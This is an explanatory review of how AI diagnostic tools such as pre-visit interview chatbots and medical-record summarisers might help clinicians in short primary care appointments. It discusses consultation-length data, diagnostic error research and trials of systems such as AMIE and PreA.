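# AI diagnostic assistance in short medical appointments

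## How short appointments limit diagnosis

AI diagnostic assistance is software that helps a clinician work out what is wrong with a patient. A clinician is anyone who diagnoses and treats patients, including doctors, nurse practitioners and, in Kenya, clinical officers, who train for fewer years than doctors. The software is a form of clinical decision support, meaning any program that gives a clinician advice about a specific patient during care. *Association between cancer risk assessment tool use and GP consultation duration* examines an older example, a cancer risk tool used by British general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors). Such a tool uses the notes, results, letters and prescriptions in a patient's electronic health record to estimate how likely the patient is to have an undiagnosed cancer.

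Many newer tools use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to read and write language. For example, a doctor can paste two pages of notes into ChatGPT, which runs on an LLM, and ask what might explain them. An LLM may be able to take in more information than a hurried doctor can and suggest conditions the doctor would miss. But it could also lead to over-reliance, in which a clinician accepts wrong AI advice that they could have recognised as wrong. Both the potential benefit and the risk depend a good deal on how much time the clinician has.

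### How long appointments last

US primary care visits last about 18 minutes on average, according to *Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing* (Neprash, Mulcahy and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's own data on 8.1 million visits in 2017, the typical doctor averaged 18.9 minutes, measured from when the doctor clicked to start the examination to when the doctor closed it. The fastest quarter of doctors averaged 14.1 minutes or less, and the slowest quarter averaged 24.6 or more. A visit booked for 30 minutes ran only 4 minutes longer than one booked for 10.

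GP visits are short in Germany and the UK. *Perceptions of time constraints among primary care physicians in Germany* (von dem Knesebeck, Koens and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2002 stopwatch study that put the German average at 7.6 minutes, the lowest of six European countries. The 128 doctors around Hamburg interviewed for the paper in 2018 and 2019 allowed 8.9 minutes for a routine consultation and 16.2 for a new patient. *Trends in clinical workload in UK primary care 2005–2019* reports that the average GP consultation stayed between 8.2 and 8.5 minutes from 2011 to 2019. A later international survey, summarised by the Royal College of GPs, found a median of 10 minutes in both the UK and Germany and 15 to 25 in the other countries. Visits are longer in Australia, where GPs reported 19.7 minutes per patient in 2025, up from 18.7 a year earlier, according to *Patient experiences of general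 practice care* from RACGP, the Australian GPs' professional college.

*Global health worker visit time variation* (Murphy, Raza and colleagues, 2026), the widest recent survey of the evidence, covers 422 studies from 81 countries. GP visits averaged 13.4 minutes. Across all kinds of health worker, the average was 21.5 minutes in high-income countries and 8.6 in low-income ones, though the low-income figure is based on only four studies. The studies' results differ so much, and they measure time in so many ways, that a single world average means little. But visits in many places are clearly shorter than 10 minutes. *International variations in primary care physician consultation time* (Irving, Neves and colleagues, 2017) found that visits averaged 5 minutes or less in 18 countries with about half of the world's people. *Drug use patterns at a Kenyan referral hospital* reports a mean visit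 of 4.3 minutes and a shortest visit of 2.1, although visits at some Kenyan primary care clinics last about 11 minutes.

### What has to fit into the time

Even 18 minutes is little time for a primary care doctor to do everything guidelines recommend. In *Revisiting the Time Needed to Provide Adult Primary Care*, Porter, Boyd and colleagues (2022) estimated that a US doctor with 2,500 adult patients would need 26.7 hours a day to do it all. They built 1,000 hypothetical patient lists from a national health survey and worked out which services each person was due. They then multiplied by the time each service takes and added visits for acute problems and paperwork time. In a second calculation, they assigned as much of this work as possible to nurses, dieticians and counsellors.

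| Hours of the doctor's time per day | Doctor alone | Doctor with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 14.1 | 2.0 |
| Chronic disease | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Acute problems | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Documentation and inbox | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Total | 26.7 | 9.3 |

This estimate of a 27-hour day is best read as a measure of how many other tasks compete with diagnosis for time. More than half of it is prevention, including 4.1 hours for counselling patients about their weight. Acute care, which is where patients usually bring new symptoms, takes 2.2 hours. The total also depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to 4.5 hours with 1,500 patients, a very helpful team and 5-minute visits for each chronic disease, and rises to 32 hours with 3,000 patients and no team. The researchers had little data on how long chronic disease visits need to be, so they assumed 10 minutes per condition. *Family Physicians as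 Team Leaders* (2009) had earlier estimated 21.7 hours, and the Commonwealth Fund, a US health policy foundation, was still using the 27-hour figure in November 2025.

A British estimate is closer to the diagnostic visit itself. The medical journal *BMJ* runs a series of articles on what a GP should cover in a 10-minute consultation about a particular symptom or concern. In *Great expectations?*, Bradley, Harper and colleagues (2024) listed every task in 44 of these articles and asked four experienced GPs how long each would take. The median estimate was 15.7 minutes for the tasks that applied to every patient, and 28.4 minutes when tasks that applied only to some patients were included. The GPs differed widely, and the one with the lowest estimates put the tasks for every patient at 9.9 minutes, just within the 10-minute limit. These estimates assume one problem per visit, but Bradley and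 colleagues cite recorded British consultations in which patients and doctors discussed an average of 2.5.

Doctors themselves describe a smaller gap. The Hamburg doctors wanted 10.1 minutes for a routine consultation and had 8.9. For a new patient they wanted 20.6 minutes and had 16.2, and 53% reported a shortfall. This makes sense, since the doctor has to take a new patient's whole history. It also suggests that the pressure on diagnosis is greatest when the doctor knows least about the patient.

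### How a clinician reaches a diagnosis

Suppose a man of 70 tells his GP that he gets out of breath on the stairs. Within a minute or so the GP has a few explanations in mind, perhaps heart failure, lung disease and anaemia. *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), by the psychologist Arthur Elstein and colleagues, describes this habit in doctors observed working with simulated patients. The doctors formed a handful of hypotheses early, before they had collected all the facts, and used them to decide what to ask next.

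The GP asks questions to distinguish between the possible causes: whether the man smoked, whether he wakes at night gasping for air, which would point to the heart, and whether his stools are black, which might mean that he is losing blood. In the physical examination, swollen ankles would support one explanation and pale eyelids another. The result is a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms and findings. Blood tests and a heart tracing may reorder the list. Then the GP has to decide whether to treat the man, refer him, or ask him to come back in two weeks.

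There is some simple arithmetic behind this. The base rate is how common a condition is among the patients being seen, before their symptoms are considered: if 10 of every 100 breathless patients of this age at the practice have heart failure, the base rate is 10%. A likelihood ratio is the factor by which a finding multiplies the odds that a patient has the condition. The general rule is

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio.

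A 10% base rate for heart failure means odds of 1 to 9. If waking at night gasping has a likelihood ratio of 3 (the figures here are invented), the odds rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. A second finding with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises them to 15 to 9, or about 63%, assuming the two findings are roughly independent. Few doctors do this calculation, but it shows how skipping a question can affect a diagnosis. A GP who stops after the first answer is left at 25%, with heart failure looking like one possibility among several.

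Researchers often test doctors and AI systems with vignettes, which are written descriptions of real or invented cases. For a hard test, they often use the NEJM case conferences, which are teaching cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A common score is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k listed. If the correct diagnosis is among a system's first three suggestions in 70 of 100 cases, its top-3 accuracy is 70%. In a vignette, someone has already asked the questions and written down the findings, so these tests leave out much of what makes a short appointment hard.

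### Where haste cuts it short

In *The influence of time pressure on adherence to guidelines in primary care* (2013), Tsiga, Panagopoulou and colleagues gave Greek GPs simulated cases with and without time pressure. Under pressure, the GPs asked fewer of the recommended questions about symptoms and examined the patient less thoroughly.

Short appointments also leave doctors little time to read the patient's record. Bradley and colleagues cite an observation study of 61 British GPs, who spent a median of 47 seconds preparing for each patient, including any reading of the notes. That is enough time to read the last entry and perhaps a list of medicines, but far too little to read a long record.

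Doctors may also settle on one diagnosis before considering the alternatives, an error called premature closure. If the breathless man used to smoke, the GP may quickly think of lung disease, find that it fits well enough, and never ask about his stools. *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) examined 100 cases of diagnostic error and found that premature closure was the most common failure of reasoning. *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (Singh, Giardina and colleagues, 2013) examined 190 errors in US primary care. In 79% of them, something had gone wrong in the visit itself, most often in the history, the examination or the choice of tests. The notes contained no differential diagnosis in about four cases out of five, though the doctors may have considered alternatives without writing them down. Neither study could show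 that the doctors had been short of time, and premature closure also happens in long appointments.

Longer appointments would also do little when the relevant information is held elsewhere. Suppose the man, who is seeing his GP about breathlessness, had carpal tunnel surgery on both wrists some years ago and is being followed by a neurologist for numb feet. Together with heart failure, these raise the possibility of amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in several organs. The surgeon, the neurologist and the GP may each have done a good job, but nobody has considered the three findings together.

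In principle, the GP's record brings together information from different providers, but only if their letters arrive. SSRS's *How care coordination varies internationally* reports that most primary care doctors surveyed in ten countries in 2025 could exchange information electronically with providers outside their practice, but timely communication remained inconsistent. Communication also varied by country and type of provider. *Ärztinnen und Ärzte in der Grundversorgung* (Dorn, 2026), which analysed the Swiss part of the survey, found that coordination between GPs and specialists worked well, but reports back from hospitals and emergency departments had become less frequent since 2022.

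### How often diagnoses go wrong

*The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) provides the most widely used US estimate, that diagnostic errors affect about 5% of adults, or 12 million people, in ordinary outpatient care each year. The estimate combines three studies in which reviewers read patients' records. A case counted as an error when the record showed a missed opportunity to make the right diagnosis sooner, and Singh, Meyer and Thomas judged that roughly half of the errors could cause harm. In England, reviewers for *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues, 2021) found missed opportunities in 4.3% of 2,057 GP consultations.

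Those two percentages are not directly comparable, because one is per adult per year and the other is per consultation. Both also depend on what the doctor wrote in the notes. If a GP never asked about black stools, the notes will probably not mention them, and a reviewer may see nothing wrong.

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023), the standard reference on serious harm, estimates that about 795,000 Americans a year die or become permanently disabled because of a wrong or late diagnosis, across hospitals and clinics. The estimate multiplies the number of new cases of each dangerous disease by the share that doctors miss and the share of missed cases that lead to death or permanent disability. It is modelled and has a wide margin of error. It is also an upper limit on the harm that better primary care visits could prevent,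 since many of these errors happen in emergency rooms and on wards.

### Whether time is the cause

The evidence that doctors miss less when they have more time is more limited than one might expect, and much of it isn't about diagnosis.

The study by Neprash and colleagues is the largest. It covers 4.4 million patients and 8,091 doctors, and it compares each doctor's longer visits with the same doctor's shorter ones, so a difference between careful and careless doctors cannot explain the result. They also adjusted for the patient's age, insurance, number of diagnoses and chronic conditions. The outcomes were three kinds of questionable prescription:

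- Antibiotics for a cold or similar infection, where they were inappropriate, came out of 55.7% of such visits. Each extra minute went with a fall of 0.11 percentage points.
- An opioid painkiller together with a benzodiazepine (a sedative), a risky combination, came out of 3.4% of visits for pain. Each extra minute went with a fall of 0.01 points.
- Drugs that older people should avoid came out of 1.1% of visits by patients of 65 or over. Here each extra minute went with a *rise* of 0.004 points, which the researchers considered too small to matter clinically.

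With millions of visits, even tiny differences reach statistical significance, so the size of each difference matters more. If the antibiotic trend is a straight line, ten more minutes would lower the rate from 55.7% to about 54.6%. The other two outcomes barely changed. Neprash and colleagues suggest this is because extra minutes in a visit about a cold go to the cold, whereas in a visit about several problems they may go to any of them, and because many of the other prescriptions were probably refills. That may be right, but the result gives little support to the idea that a few more minutes would transform a doctor's decisions, and none of the three outcomes is a missed diagnosis.

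Comparisons between countries provide even weaker evidence. Irving and colleagues found that countries with longer consultations had fewer hospital admissions for diabetes, but not for asthma or chronic lung disease. They found no relationship between consultation length and emergency department visits or the use of scans. They tested about ten outcomes, some in only five or seven countries, so a few positive results are hard to interpret. They also cite a Cochrane review (a systematic review that follows a strict common standard) that found too little trial evidence to tell whether longer consultations benefit patients.

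*Contact time in GP Care* (Reif, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) reached much the same position eight years later. Across 150 studies, it found mixed evidence that time with the doctor affects health, nearly all of it correlational. It also points out that patients tend to go more often in countries with short visits, which average visit length doesn't show. A German patient who sees the GP for 8 minutes three times may get as much attention as someone with a single 24-minute appointment, and the gaps between visits give the illness time to show clearer symptoms. Irving and colleagues looked for this trade-off and found no significant one, so the question remains unsettled.

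The link between longer visits and better diagnosis is clearest for psychological problems. *Do longer consultations improve the management of psychological problems in general practice?* (Hutton and Gunn, 2007) reviewed 29 papers and found some evidence that longer consultations go with more accurate diagnosis. But the review found no relevant randomised trial, and cause and effect could easily run the other way, since a conversation about depression takes longer than one about a sore ear. In one Swedish study in the review, consultations for psychological problems lasted 28 minutes and those for physical problems lasted 14. In two British practices with average visits of 8 and 5 minutes, the share of psychological diagnoses was nearly the same, at 7.5% and 7.1%.

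Experiments can settle whether time pressure lowers diagnostic accuracy, but their conditions are less realistic. In *Does Time Pressure Have a Negative Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy?* (2016), ALQahtani, Rotgans and colleagues had 42 trainee specialists in Saudi Arabia diagnose written cases. Some of them saw messages that they were falling behind schedule. They spent 96 seconds on a case, compared with 152 for the others, and their accuracy score was 0.33, compared with 0.51. This is a large effect, and because the experiment allocated doctors to groups, it can't be explained by harder patients taking longer. Feeling rushed may contribute to the drop in accuracy as much as the lost seconds do. Von dem Knesebeck and colleagues cite a follow-up experiment in which time pressure lowered accuracy by raising the doctors' stress.

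In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (2014), Norman, Sherbino and colleagues told one group of Canadian trainees to work quickly and another to be careful and thorough. The careful group took about 20 seconds longer per case, but both groups got about 45% right. Nobody was falling behind schedule in this experiment, so it does not contradict the Saudi one. Together, the two suggest that hurrying a doctor does harm, but giving a little extra time to one who is not rushed may not help. For instance, a few more seconds will not help a trainee who has never heard of the disease.

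## Taking the patient's history before the appointment

A patient in a US primary care visit usually does less than half the talking. *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models* cites studies in which the conversation lasts about 11 to 18 minutes and the doctor speaks 1.13 to 1.45 times as much as the patient. At those ratios, a patient has six or seven minutes of a 15-minute conversation to describe the problem, answer questions and bring up anything else.

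An AI interview before the visit gives the patient more time to answer questions without lengthening the visit. The patient answers a chatbot's questions at home or in the waiting room, and the clinician reads a summary before they meet. A breathless man of 70 could spend twenty minutes the evening before on questions about his smoking, his symptoms at night and his stools, with his medicine boxes in front of him. His GP could then use the visit to check the answers and examine him. But the GP has to find time to read the summary, which can't be more accurate or complete than the answers the patient typed.

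### How AMIE conducts an interview

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is an LLM-based system for this kind of interview. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that interviewed patients at a Boston clinic. It ran on general-purpose Google models with no extra medical training. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 interviews, then switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. They expected the switch to lower performance only slightly. AMIE followed detailed interviewing instructions, which the developers refined using feedback from clinicians and practice conversations with AI-simulated patients.

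During the chat, AMIE keeps four things up to date: a summary of the patient's account, a working differential diagnosis, a list of gaps in the information, and a draft plan for tests and treatment. The working differential and the gaps determine what it asks next, much as early hypotheses guided the doctors whom Elstein observed. If anaemia were on the list for the breathless man and he had mentioned nothing about bleeding, that gap could prompt a question about his stools. The interview has five phases:

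1. Intake: AMIE greets the patient and asks for basic details and the main complaint.
2. History taking: it asks about the symptoms and relevant history, choosing each question in light of the answers so far.
3. Diagnostic validation: it asks questions that could separate the leading possibilities, then summarises the account so that the patient can correct it.
4. Assessment: it presents possible diagnoses, with disclaimers, as things to discuss with the clinician.
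5. Wrap-up: it answers further questions, and sometimes revises its assessment, until the patient ends the chat.

The summary in the third phase can catch a misunderstanding. It can't catch something that neither AMIE nor the patient has mentioned.

The early evidence on AMIE came from simulations. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), actors played patients in 149 invented cases and held text chats with AMIE and with primary care doctors, in random order. The actors and specialists then rated both. AMIE did better than the doctors at diagnosis in these early studies, but Brodeur and colleagues point out that the doctors had to type, which is not how they normally work. Palepu (2026) reports in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* that Google has since extended AMIE to live video, though again only in simulated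 consultations.

### The Boston study

The Boston study was AMIE's first test with real patients in a clinic. It ran from April to November 2025 at a Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center primary care practice with about 40,000 patients. One hundred adults with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand, each about a single complaint. A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk of clinical harm or of harming themselves or others, became very distressed, or asked to stop. The patient's clinician then received a summary and the transcript, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. Eight weeks after the visit, three physicians read the patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. Google's parent company paid for the study, which *The Lancet* published in October 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study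 in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*).

No supervising physician had to stop a chat. Brodeur and colleagues describe three cases in which the supervisor added to or corrected the chat. One asked about further symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports corrections or additions in up to six chats.

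None of the hundred chats was stopped, which is a good result, but the sample is small. If 3% of such chats needed stopping, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of seeing none in a hundred, so a true rate of up to roughly 3% is hard to rule out. Clinic staff had also screened out anyone who needed emergency care, so the study didn't test whether AMIE would recognise an emergency.

AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 88 (90%) of the 98 patients who went on to their appointments, always within the first seven entries. The diagnosis was among the first three entries in 75% of cases and was the first entry in 56%. These counts include eight patients for whom AMIE listed a diagnosis very close to the final one rather than an exact match.

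For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on clinicians' judgement. Most of the clinicians who answered a survey had read AMIE's output before the visit, so some of the agreement between their diagnoses and AMIE's may reflect its influence on them. AMIE did slightly better on these 52 diagnoses than on the 46 that a test confirmed. Such influence would produce this difference, but the difference was not statistically significant, and complaints that clear up without tests may be easier to diagnose.

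Eight physicians, with three assigned to each case, also compared AMIE's work with the clinicians' without knowing which was which. They judged the two differential diagnoses equal in 67 cases, the clinician's better in 18 and AMIE's better in 13. They judged the management plans (the proposed tests, treatment and follow-up) equal in 47 cases, the clinician's better in 26 and AMIE's better in 25. The physicians then rated each differential and plan separately on a five-point scale.

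| Cases with the top mark, out of 98 | AMIE | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the differential | 59 | 66 |
| Appropriateness of the plan | 64 | 74 |
| Safety of the plan | 86 | 87 |
| Cost-effectiveness of the plan | 66 | 86 |
| Practicality of the plan | 73 | 91 |

Only the differences in cost-effectiveness and practicality were statistically significant. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that because AMIE could not examine the patient or read the record, it had to keep more possibilities open and so proposed a less economical set of tests.

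The clinicians could do both, and they also had AMIE's transcript, so the comparison put AMIE at a disadvantage. Because they had the transcript, their lists don't show what they would have thought of unaided, and the study can't be used to tell whether AMIE named diagnoses they would have missed. The researchers also cut the two lists for each patient to the same length to disguise their origin, which usually meant removing the end of AMIE's. The disguise only partly worked. The raters guessed the lists' origin in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right, or 59% of all cases.

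### Effects on the Boston visits

Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. For 16 of those visits, they said they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's output. For the other 44, they found it helpful in 33 and somewhat unhelpful in 4. In 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did, and in 18% that it had not.

In interviews, ten clinicians described starting the visit by verifying information rather than gathering it, and compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. Some disliked receiving the transcript outside their usual preparation time because they ended up reviewing the same patient twice. In a practice where a GP has 47 seconds to prepare, a second review could cancel much of the benefit.

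The study was single-arm, so every patient used AMIE. Without a similar group who went straight to their appointments, the study can't show whether the interviews shortened visits or improved diagnoses. Clinicians may report that a summary changed a visit, but they don't know how the visit would have gone without it. Patients and clinicians also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful and their ratings more generous.

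The participants also differed from the clinic's usual patients. They needed a laptop or desktop computer, an account on the patient portal and English as their main language. The study excluded pregnancy-related and mental health complaints. More than half of the clinic's urgent care visits in those months were by people over 60, whereas 51% of the participants were under 50. Of the 114 who started, 14 did not finish, mostly because of technical problems or departures from the study's procedure. Two of the 14 had to leave because they wanted help with a pregnancy-related or mental health problem rather than the complaint on the booking.

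The supervisors noticed that older patients often needed a long time to complete the interview because they typed slowly and had long medication lists and complicated histories. A short appointment is also especially likely to be too short for these patients, so they may benefit most from an interview beforehand, even if they may also find it hardest to complete.

Asking more questions did not always make AMIE's differential more accurate. Brodeur and colleagues tracked the working differential through each chat and found that it was often accurate very early. In the 55 chats where AMIE's first choice turned out to be right, accuracy improved further as the chat went on. In the others, accuracy ended about where it started, yet AMIE's stated confidence rose in both groups. The researchers liken this to premature closure in doctors. A clinician reading AMIE's summary therefore can't rely on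 its stated confidence to judge whether the differential is accurate.

### Randomised trials of pre-visit chatbots

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of PreA, a chatbot built on a small OpenAI model, with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. PreA asked patients about their problem and wrote a report for the specialist with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. A third of the patients used PreA alone before seeing the specialist, a third used it with a staff member's help, and a third, the comparison group, saw the specialist without using it.

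Patients who used the PreA chatbot without staff help spent 3.5 minutes on the chat, and specialists took about 15 seconds to read each report. The consultation then lasted 3.14 minutes, 29% less than the 4.41 minutes for patients without PreA. Including reading time, specialists saved about a minute per patient. Patients spent more time overall, 6.7 minutes with the chatbot and the specialist compared with 4.4 minutes with the specialist alone. Staff help made no significant difference.

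Specialists seem to have used the saved minute to see more patients. Those in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues outside it, although the researchers matched these two groups of doctors rather than assigning them at random. Patients who used PreA still rated ease of communication higher than those who didn't (3.99 out of 5 against 3.44) and found the doctor more attentive. They knew they had used the chatbot, which may have affected their answers.

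The evidence on quality is weaker. Specialists rated PreA's reports far more useful for coordinating care than the control reports (3.69 against 1.73). But *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of AI-assisted intake, points out that the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex. Almost any account of the illness would have been rated more useful than that.

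Tao and colleagues also had experts compare PreA's reports with the specialists' notes. The diagnoses agreed in about two thirds of cases, and outright disagreement was rare. In most of the remaining cases the specialist had left that part of the notes blank. PreA's diagnoses scored 4.49 for quality and the specialists' scored 2.49, but the scoring included those blanks and left out the cases of disagreement. The difference in scores mainly shows that PreA wrote fuller notes than specialists who had a few minutes per patient. Nobody followed the patients to find out which diagnoses were correct.

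The specialists' own notes on history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment were much the same with and without PreA. Tao and colleagues take this as evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. The trial also found no sign that PreA changed their diagnoses. The best-supported benefit is that specialists reached similar decisions in less time.

Training an AI on short appointments can teach it the shortcuts that hurried doctors take. In a side experiment, the researchers further trained a copy of PreA on 515 real Chinese primary care consultations, whose average length ranged from about 1.5 to 4 minutes. With simulated patients, this copy left out standard questions, gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases and scored 2.47 for diagnosis, compared with 4.67 for the original.

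Chatbots can also change a visit when only the patient uses them. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues gave randomly chosen patients at a large Chinese public hospital access to a chatbot that discussed their symptoms and offered advice. The experiment covered more than 10,000 visits. Only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot, but among all patients with access, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23%.

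These changes matched the chatbot's advice. It nearly always attached warnings when it discussed medicines, and it recommended tests without reservations 94.5% of the time. Doctors said that patients with access to the chatbot described their symptoms more clearly, but these patients were less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the extra tests caught illnesses that a hurried doctor would have missed or were unnecessary.

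Low uptake is a practical problem that recurred in a Google study of 802 US adults. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot that led patients through set steps with a plain chatbot on the same model. Afterwards, 73.8% of the first group felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of the second. But of the 5,960 people who enrolled, only 1,656 started, and patients completed just 58% of the conversations in the analysis. In Boston, where patients received $25 to $50 and had a physician on the line, 100 of 114 finished. Tan and colleagues did not measure diagnosis, and patients' ratings had no significant correlation with those of the clinicians who reviewed the chats, which suggests that patients can feel prepared without having given a good history.

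### What patients leave out

The main weakness of an AI interview is that patients leave out or misdescribe facts. The clearest evidence is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford study that gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios of everyday illness. They had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and health websites.

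When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the LLMs, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without an LLM as for people using one. The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3% of the time. People using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, no better than people without them.

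The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of the chats, well below what they achieved with the full text. Bean and colleagues read 30 chats closely and found that in 16 the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and received narrow answers. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

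The remaining loss of accuracy came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per chat, about a third of them correct, and participants' choices were correct only slightly more often. This matters less before an appointment, because a clinician will read the list. But the details patients leave out matter just as much, since a clinician who relies on the summary may never learn of them.

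The Oxford results probably overstate the problem for a system like AMIE. The study tested general chatbots from 2024 that mostly waited for the user to volunteer information, whereas AMIE leads the interview and looks for gaps. The participants also worked from a page of text. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than the page contains, although they may also be frightened, in pain or embarrassed.

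Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with an LLM playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores on a scenario did not predict how real people would do on it. The developers of both AMIE and PreA used simulated patients to refine their systems, so that stage may have missed the omissions that real patients make.

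The physicians who rated AMIE's interviews in Boston gave the top mark for drawing out the main complaint in 97 of 98 cases, and they found few faults with the rest of the history. But they were reading transcripts, so their high marks don't show that the histories were complete. A transcript can look complete even if the breathless man never mentions his wrist operations and AMIE never asks about them.

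## Reading the whole medical record

The wrist operations that the breathless man never mentioned may still be in his record, perhaps in a surgeon's letter from six years ago. His GP could find the letter by reading the whole record, but rarely has the time. An LLM can process the record in under a minute, but the summary it gives the GP may omit the letter.

### How long a record takes to read

Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the words in the notes available at 730,968 emergency department visits in a Wisconsin health system. In 2006, the year its electronic record began, the median was 5 notes and 1,735 words. By 2022 it was 359 notes and 58,662 words, excluding laboratory results, scan reports and notes from other organisations.

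*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined six years of notes on nearly 2 million patients at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia. The median record had 4,285 words, but the mean was 16,826 because some records are very long. People who go to emergency departments probably have longer records than most.

The table shows how long it would take to read such records from start to finish at 240 words a minute, an assumed speed.

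| Record | Words | Time to read |
|---|---|---|
| Median patient at Penn Medicine, 2015–2020 | 4,285 | 18 minutes |
| Median emergency visit in Wisconsin, 2022 | 58,662 | 4 hours |
| Longest 19% of emergency records in Wisconsin, 2022–23 | over 206,000 | over 14 hours |

Even the Penn record would use up an average US primary care visit. The median Wisconsin record would fill more than 13 of them.

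At the same speed, British GPs could read about 190 words in the 47 seconds they spend preparing, less than the typical physician's note at Penn (294 words). American doctors seem to spend longer. In *Physicians' Use of Electronic Health Record Data Elements and Decision Support Tools*, a survey about heart failure care, 64% of generalists reported spending 3 to 10 minutes in the record before a visit. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* found 1.1 hours of chart review for every 8 hours of scheduled appointments, which works out to only about 2.5 minutes for an 18-minute visit. A doctor with the full 10 minutes could read 2,400 words, or 4% of the median Wisconsin record.

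Doctors skim and search records rather than reading them from start to finish, and they often know the patient already. Steinkamp and colleagues also found that 50.1% of the text duplicated earlier notes word for word. But the new information is scattered across many notes. A telephone note at Penn held 42 new words on average, so a doctor would have to open about a dozen to find 500. In *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views*, 29 physicians reviewed complex cases with software that organised the record, and they still took 24 minutes on average.

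On volume alone, then, the claim that AI can absorb more of a record than a doctor can is correct.

### How the software gets through a record

One method is to load the whole record into the model. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which Stanford built into its record software. The clinician chooses which sources and dates to include, and ChatEHR sends the notes, test results, medication orders and other data to an LLM with the clinician's question. Most answers arrive within 20 seconds, though large records can take up to 50.

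An LLM can process only a limited amount of text at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The median Wisconsin record was about 98,000 tokens long, and roughly two thirds of ChatEHR queries exceeded 120,000. When a record is too long for the model, ChatEHR splits it into parts, which the LLM processes in parallel. This could separate related facts, such as the man's wrist operations and his numb feet, so that the LLM never processes them together.

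The other method is to search the record and give the LLM only the relevant passages. Gao, Balu and colleagues describe a tool of this kind at Duke Health in North Carolina in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*. An LLM plans the search, pulls passages from notes, results and uploaded documents, and writes an answer from them. This works well when the clinician knows what to ask for, but it may miss an important fact that seems unrelated to the question. A search for causes of breathlessness would probably return notes about the heart and lungs, and could easily miss a letter about carpal tunnel surgery.

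*Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) compares the two methods. Searching the notes and then ranking the passages by relevance did better overall than loading all the notes, and was better at identifying when the notes didn't contain the answer. Loading all the notes did better on questions about how a patient's condition had developed over time, which is the kind of question the breathless man's case raises.

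For those questions, the software also has to build a timeline, extracting each event from the notes and working out a date or range of dates. Suppose a note from 2021 mentions "wrist surgery three years ago", and a doctor copies the sentence into a note in 2024. A system that relies on the later note will date the operation to 2021 instead of 2018. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which builds timelines for mental health patients, labels each date with how certain it is. The researchers scored the timelines on meaning, completeness, dates and invented events. Only people checked for invented events, because LLMs can miss plausible ones.

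Medicine and problem lists cause similar trouble. The man's cardiologist may have stopped a tablet that his neurologist's letters still list. The software has to match different names for the same drug, find the most recent decision, and determine whether a drug missing from the latest list was stopped or just left out. When Gao and colleagues checked Scout's answers by hand, they found that outdated information was one of the main kinds of error.

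Scout links each statement to the passage it came from so that a clinician can check it quickly. Penn Medicine's *Chart Hero*, which was in testing in January 2026, does the same. These links make invented statements easier to catch, but they don't reveal omissions, and the linked note may itself be wrong.

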